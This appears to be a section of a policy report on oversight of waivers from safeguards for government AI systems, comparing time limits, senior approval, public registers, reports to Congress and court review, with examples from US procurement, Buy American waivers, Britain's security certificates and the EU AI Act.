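A short emergency waiver with a later review avoids most of this burden. In the first Huawei waiver, the intelligence director let the Pentagon keep buying essential supplies until 30 September 2020 while the review of its request continued (Lange and Petrov, 2020). He granted a longer waiver the day before the temporary one expired. It had the same scope, so it is unclear how thorough the review was.

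A Chief AI Officer could allow an AI system to be used for 30 days without a required safeguard, and the waiver would end unless a more senior official approved a longer one within that time. Thirty days is long enough to read a risk assessment but often too short to run the missing test. The rule would have to count all emergency periods for the same system together, or an agency could grant them one after another, as the Army did with its six urgent contracts for surveillance balloons. It should also cap the number of users or searches, because an agency can run many face searches in a month.

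### Time limits for autonomous weapons

Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to require notice when autonomous weapons waivers are extended, and regular updates on any waiver without an end date. These proposals are modest, because a waiver would continue even if the committees objected. Presidents also announce every renewal of a national emergency, and Congress has stopped only one. The defence committees are better placed than most to respond, because they write a defence act every year and could use it to attach a condition to the weapon.

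Under section 1061, the Pentagon must already state how long it expects each waiver to last, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* shows that this duty also covers any directive that replaces the current one. Congress could go further with a small change, making the stated duration a binding limit. The department might respond by forecasting five years for every waiver, so the duration would need a cap, such as one year. Renewal could then depend on the results of any testing the service had done in the meantime.

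Basumallik and colleagues also suggest that if Congress writes detailed autonomous weapons rules into law, it could let them expire after one or two years, so that it has to revisit them. That would keep the rules up to date, but a safeguard would end if Congress did not renew it, whereas the expiry of a waiver restores the safeguard. Defence contractors and the military services would notice a waiver that was about to end and ask for more time. Few people have the same interest in renewing a rule that protects strangers. A review date that leaves the rule in force until Congress changes it would avoid this problem.

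### Higher approval for civilian AI

The easiest step for civilian agencies would be to require OMB approval for waiver renewals and leave the first decision with the Chief AI Officer. OMB already receives a report of each waiver, and only one is visible so far, so the extra work would be trivial. But OMB also promotes AI adoption, which would make it a less independent judge than the intelligence director was for the Pentagon's contracts.

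If this change applied only to waivers, more officials would reclassify systems instead, so the same approval should cover decisions that a presumed high-impact system is not high-impact. The 2025 inventory contains 110 such decisions, which one reviewer could read in 11 weeks at half a day each. OMB could reduce the work by reading only the law enforcement and biometric cases, where a mistake is likely to deprive someone of their liberty.

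### Ending a waiver when the model changes

A one-year waiver could cover several successive models, so it could instead end when the model changes. NSPM-11 already requires government approval before a vendor materially alters AI that the armed forces rely on, and whoever approves the new model could also decide whether the old waiver should carry over.

Defining a change is difficult because vendors adjust models constantly, and either side could call a new model an update. The Nunn-McCurdy experience suggests measuring from the original version rather than the latest. Suppose that a face-matching tool returns a wrong match in 2% of searches when the officer signs the waiver, that each update adds one percentage point, and that the waiver ends if the rate rises by two points. If the agency compares each version with the one in the waiver, the waiver ends at the second update, when the rate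 reaches 4%, but it never ends if the agency compares each version only with the one before.

An agency can apply that rule only if it runs at least a short test on each version, so the rule works for waivers of impact assessments or independent reviews but not for waivers of testing itself. If nobody has tested the model, any replacement of the underlying model should end the waiver.

Vendors release models every few months, so officials might face four renewals a year and start signing them without reading. A short grace period after each release would let them review several changes together. The waiver would still need a final date, or an agency could keep running an outdated model just to preserve its waiver. Security patches would have to be exempt from triggering a renewal, or an agency could lose its waiver by fixing a known vulnerability.

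## Public registers, reports to legislators and outside review

Time limits and senior signatures leave waiver decisions inside the government. Registers, reports and courts involve people who did not want the waiver, such as a rival company, an opposition legislator or a person harmed by an untested system. Expecting awkward questions from them can make an official reconsider a waiver, but only if someone reads the register or report and can act on it.

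### Posting contract justifications

Since 2009, US agencies have generally had to publish their justifications for skipping competition. Congress ordered this in the defence act for fiscal 2008, and it seems to have drawn little attention, since the Federal Register (2010) records comments from only nine respondents. The current rule, FAR's *Availability of the justification* (2026), gives agencies 14 days after the award to publish, or 30 days for urgent contracts, and requires the document to stay online for 30 days. An agency can therefore lawfully take down the justification for an urgent contract two months after the award, though the contract may run for a year.

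An agency need not post a justification if doing so would disclose its needs and compromise national security. The test for using the national security exception to competition is almost the same, so the public is least likely to see justifications that rely on that exception. Some become public anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026) cites one for hotel rooms in Kyiv, where advance notice could have endangered State Department staff. Such a need may be much less sensitive once the trip is over.

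Agencies have often neglected their duty to post justifications. In its 2014 urgency audit, *Noncompetitive Contracting*, GAO could not confirm that agencies had posted 15 of the 34 justifications on time, or at all. Officials posted five of them only after the auditors asked. Four Pentagon justifications could not have met the 30-day limit because officials signed them 58 to 314 days after the award. The Army posted one of these four, for a three-month purchase of satellite equipment, 90 days after the contract had expired.

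Officials mostly said the lapses were oversights, and the regulation did not require them to keep proof of posting. After the audit, the State Department told staff to post urgent justifications within 30 days even if signatures were missing, and USAID added posting to its tracking database, according to GAO. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Oversight program* requires monthly checks of signatures and posting dates. Nobody seems to have repeated GAO's count, so it is unclear how much these steps achieved. In July 2025 an inspector general found that GSA, which runs the website where justifications appear, had not approved the justification for a $13.7 million order for IT research licences and consulting before awarding it, and had not posted the justification (the GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA's OAS Awarded an Invalid $13.7 Million Task Order*).

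GAO found about half of its 65 class justifications by searching the public site where they were posted, so a register can expose a class waiver that would not show up in spending data.

It is harder to show that publication makes officials use exceptions to competition less often. From fiscal 2015 to 2025, agencies awarded between 31% and 38% of contract money each year without full and open competition, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2025, 73% of the money awarded under the seven exceptions went to contracts that cited a single capable source, nearly the same share as at the Defense Department from 2007 to 2010. These figures cover different agencies and cannot show what would have happened without publication, but they contain no sign of a large effect.

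The quality of the justifications seems to depend more on the instructions officials receive than on publication. The Air Force, Army and Navy all had the same duty to publish. The Air Force and Army also had guidance telling officials to put a figure on the harm from delay, and nearly all of their urgent justifications did so. One Air Force justification estimated that bringing a second drone maker up to standard would cost $5.7 million and take at least three months. In four justifications for surveillance systems, the Navy said only that using other suppliers would duplicate costs or cause delays. For AI waivers, a form with fields for the system's measured error rate and the date of its last test would probably improve justifications more than a general demand for transparency.

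### The Made in America waiver website

Buy American laws generally require agencies to choose American-made goods, but agencies can waive them if, for example, nobody in the country makes the item. Since 2021, an agency has had to publish a request for such a waiver before granting it and allow at least 15 days for public comment. This gives manufacturers a chance to say they can supply the product. Agencies can skip the comment period for urgent purchases, but they must report those waivers within 30 days of the award.

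The Made in America Office, the OMB unit that reviews proposed waivers, lets anyone download the lists, which is more than most security registers offer. By June 2023, 17 agencies had reported 745 waivers for goods such as laboratory equipment, freight containers and weapons parts, although the total may include duplicates. Five agencies had reported nearly 85% of the waivers on the office's site in January 2023.

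The lists still had large gaps when GAO audited them in 2023. Agencies could not report one of the seven types of waiver, used when the American product costs too much. OMB had no procedure for deleting duplicates or adding waivers that agencies had granted without its approval, so the site could omit the cases that most needed attention. The site also lacked the results of routine audits, which the law required, and users found it hard to search. OMB told GAO in September 2025 that it planned no further action on four of the audit's recommendations. By January 2026, GSA had paused work on an agreement with OMB about the site's future while the administration considered changes to the programme.

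Nobody has measured whether publication reduced the number of waivers or improved them. GAO recommended that OMB set goals and measures for the website, but OMB disagreed, saying this was GSA's job. The effect of publication would be hard to isolate because the Made in America Office started reviewing waivers the same year the website opened, so either could explain a fall in waivers.

The comment period is the feature most worth copying. If CBP had to give 15 days' notice before using a face-matching tool without an independent test, a laboratory could offer to run the test, and a researcher could point to published error rates. They would have less incentive to respond than a manufacturer, who stands to gain a sale. But even one credible offer would make it hard for CBP to claim that testing was impossible.

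### Britain's certificates and the EU's hidden register

Britain publishes some of its national security exemptions, even when they concern its spy agencies. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, an organisation can set aside many of its duties to the people whose data it holds if national security requires it. A Cabinet minister or senior law officer can sign a certificate that is conclusive evidence of that need. The minister must send the certificate to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, who must publish the minister's name, the date and the text. The minister can withhold the text, for instance on security grounds, but the Commissioner still publishes the name and date.

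The published list contains well under a hundred certificates. The act sets no time limit on them, though they have typically lasted five years. Each certificate names the organisation and the legal provisions it may set aside, but the act allows a general description of the data. A reader cannot tell how many people a certificate affects or how often officials rely on it. An organisation can also use the exemption without a certificate, because a certificate matters only if somebody challenges the claim. The register therefore works as a list of class waivers, and it probably misses many uses.

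A general certificate can still be challenged. Norman Baker, a member of Parliament, asked the Security Service, MI5, whether it held data on him. The service refused to confirm or deny that it did, relying on a certificate that covered all such requests. In 2001 a tribunal quashed the certificate because it was wider than national security required, and a new one made the service consider requests individually. The case arose under an earlier version of the act, but people directly affected can still appeal.

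The EU's AI Act requires vendors and public bodies to register most high-risk systems in a public database, but those used for policing, migration and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national supervisors can read. Vendors must also register any system on the sensitive list that they have decided is not high-risk.

The act requires less information in the register's secure entries than in its public ones. Secure entries omit the description of the system's data and operating logic, the vendor's grounds for any claim that the system is not high-risk, and the summary of the public body's assessment of the effects on people's rights. Supervisors can demand the documents under other powers, but the entries give them little basis for deciding which systems to examine more closely. Secrecy is a reason to withhold these details from the public,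 but not to leave them out of the regulator's own list.

It is too early to say how the register works in practice. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for these high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed dropping the requirement to register systems that vendors have judged not to be high-risk, so the register would no longer show which systems had been reclassified.

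### Reports to legislators

Legislators can see material that a public register must leave out. When the Pentagon adds a classified annex to a section 1061 notice of an autonomous weapons waiver, committee members can read the annex, but they can't quote it in a debate or show it to an outside engineer. Congress was therefore wise to keep the main facts in the unclassified part. It could also let the committees or the department publish the unclassified part after a delay.

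Telling a legislator does not guarantee action, as the Pentagon's 2023 letter to Eleanor Holmes Norton about silent helicopter flights showed. A letter to one member is easier to overlook than a recurring report that a committee's staff expects and compares with the previous one.

Late or missing reports are a common weakness, as with the State Department's overdue list of countries that use child soldiers. The fiscal 2026 defence act ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. By the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign that the committee existed, but the act did not require the department to tell anyone. Senator Jim Banks had written to ask for a briefing. Congress can apply more pressure by withholding money. In the same act, it held back a quarter of the Defense Secretary's travel budget until the department handed over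 items including unedited video of strikes on boats.

Reporting duties can also expire, as the yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons does at the end of 2029. If the section 1061 notices continue after that, the committees will still learn of each waiver, but they will no longer receive the list of weapons that went through review. If the department issued three waivers in a year, the committees could not tell from the notices alone whether it had reviewed 40 weapons or four.

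Some senators want statutory reporting requirements to expire by default. In December 2024 Senator Roger Wicker introduced the FoRGED Act, a bill to simplify defence purchasing. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Fostering Reform and Government Efficiency in Defense Act* (2024), has a section headed "Automatic sunset for future statutory reporting requirements". Congress adopted key provisions of the bill in the fiscal 2026 defence act, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary*, but it is unclear whether automatic expiry was among them.

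There is a good case for cutting some reports, since staff who write ones that nobody reads could be doing something else. Congress passed a law in 1995 that ended a long list of old reporting duties by default. But automatic expiry doesn't distinguish useless reports from unwelcome ones. The Senate Armed Services Committee's earlier version of the 2026 act was more careful. According to the committee's *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary*, it would have made the Pentagon list the reports that had no end date and little or no value, leaving Congress to decide which to drop. The Pentagon would still have chosen what went on the list, so the committees would have had to check it for reports that were merely inconvenient.

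### Courts and tribunals

A reviewer who can reject a waiver can do more than one who can only read it. An exception in EU law, now Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, lets governments protect essential security interests in the arms trade and withhold sensitive information. The EU's Court of Justice reads the exception narrowly and expects the government to prove that it applies.

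For many years Italy bought helicopters for its police, fire service and coastguard directly from the Italian manufacturer Agusta. Italy argued that the helicopters could also serve military purposes and that it needed to protect confidential information. In April 2008 the court rejected both arguments. The exception covered only goods meant for specifically military purposes, so a possible military use was not enough. Italy could have protected its information by requiring bidders to keep it confidential.

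In October of that year, the court ruled against a 2003 ministerial decree that had let Italy skip the normal purchasing rules when buying light helicopters for the police and fire service. The decree was in effect a class waiver. The rulings did not by themselves cancel purchases that Italy had already made, and the first case had taken more than two years in court. In 2009 the EU adopted a directive with purchasing procedures that protect classified information, which weakened the excuse for avoiding competition. But a Commission evaluation in 2016 found that governments still did much of their defence buying outside the directive.

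Canada shows how a government can take away an outside body's power to review purchases. The Canadian International Trade Tribunal hears companies' complaints about federal purchases. Trade agreements let the government invoke a national security exception, and in 2012 Shared Services Canada, the federal IT agency, invoked it for all its email, network and data centre purchases. Hewlett-Packard complained about one of the agency's computing contracts, and in 2017 the tribunal held that invoking the exception did not automatically end its authority to hear the case.

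The government responded by changing the regulations in 2019. The tribunal must now dismiss a complaint if an assistant deputy minister, or someone of equal rank, signed a letter approving the exception before the contract was awarded. It can check the signature and the date, but it can no longer review whether the purchase had anything to do with national security. The change assured agencies that a complaint would not expose sensitive work, but it also removed their main reason to invoke the exception carefully.

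In the United States, companies can take a complaint to GAO or the Court of Federal Claims. The Congressional Research Service describes two cases in which reviewers separated weak justifications from strong ones. In the first, the Labor Department gave companies eight days to show that they could run a job training centre in Kentucky, then awarded the contract to the existing operator the next day. GAO upheld a rival's protest because the department could not have considered the rival's submission. In the second, the court upheld a 100-day contract to clear debris after a tornado. The Army's engineers had compared four ways of buying the work and explained why even the fastest competition would take at least 30 days. GAO's decisions do not bind agencies, but agencies usually follow them, and a protest normally halts the contract while GAO decides.

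Only a company with a direct economic interest can file a protest. A traveller misidentified by a face-matching tool could not, and Vought's memorandum on AI use gives the public no rights to enforce. If agencies wrote the safeguard into the invitation to bid, rivals could protest a waiver, because GAO upholds protests when an agency relaxes a stated requirement for the winner alone. A company that had paid to have its product tested would have good reason to object to a waiver for one that had not. This would not help with a purchase from a single source, such as CBP's, unless a rival came forward. In the EU, the Commission can sue even when no company complains.

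### Publication and adversaries

The main objection to disclosing waivers is that it reveals weaknesses. If an agency announced that a border tool had never been tested against altered photographs, smugglers would know what to try. Even a harmless-looking entry can help someone who combines it with others. The objection is strongest for detailed entries about military systems, and weaker for purchases like CBP's, where the agency had already revealed the vendor, the price, the number of licences and the office that would use them.

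One option is to split each waiver record into a public entry and a classified file. The public entry would give the agency, the broad type of use, the safeguard waived, the legal ground, the approval and end dates, and the number of systems covered. The classified file would hold the product's name, the test results, the locations and the full reasoning. An agency with few waivers could combine them into quarterly totals and publish after a delay, so that a sudden entry did not reveal an operation. Contracting offices already do part of this work. SOFARS's *Public Disclosure of J&A Documents for Noncompetitive Contracts* (2023) requires special operations buyers to complete a security review before posting a justification.

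Spending totals alone can't show whether emergencies were real, but they can help Congress decide where to look. The Department of Homeland Security spent $585.5 million under the urgency exception in fiscal 2025 and $16.9 billion in the first half of fiscal 2026. The later figure is about 29 times the earlier one, in half the time, and makes up 92% of the government's total under that exception. The Congressional Research Service found the jump in procurement data and reported it within three months, without disclosing anything about an operation.

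Someone independent then has to read the classified files. Inspectors general, who investigate their own departments, have the clearances, but the president dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, so their independence is not secure. GAO answers to Congress and also has cleared staff, although it has sometimes struggled to get access to intelligence agencies. Either could read every waiver and a random fifth of the reclassifications, which would have been 22 files from the 2025 inventory, and publish the share that the evidence did not support. That figure would reveal no secrets and would provide the check on accuracy that the AI record lacks.

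### Five designs applied to one purchase

Suppose CBP wanted to use its Clearview licences without an independent review. It might use a waiver, a class waiver if the rules allowed one, a reclassification or an exclusion. An oversight system provides a check on any of these decisions if the decision expires by default, or if someone outside the office that made it can learn of it and object.

Reports to legislators currently cover only waivers, because nobody has to notify Congress of a reclassification. Outside review covers the most, since a court can decide whether a label or an exclusion was correct, but someone who knows about the decision has to bring a complaint. It would therefore work best alongside a public register. Exclusions are the hardest to detect, and the easiest improvement would be to require agencies to publish how many systems they have excluded.

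| Design | Waiver | Class waiver | Reclassification | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Yes, if someone else decides on renewal | Yes, but one renewal covers every tool | No, the new label has no end date | No |
| Higher approval | Yes, if the approver does not need the tool | Partly, with one signature for every tool | Only if the rule extends approval to it | No, the agency classifies its own systems |
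| Public register | Yes | Yes, if the entry lists the tools covered | Yes, where the rule requires an entry and a reason | Rarely; Britain's certificates come closest |
| Report to legislators | Yes, usually after the decision | Yes, if the report lists the tools covered | No, unless Congress widens the duty | No, unless Congress asks for a count |
| Outside review | Yes, if someone entitled to complain finds out | Yes, as with Italy's helicopter decree | Yes, if the reviewer can examine the tool's actual use | In the EU, yes; Canada's tribunal checks only the letter |
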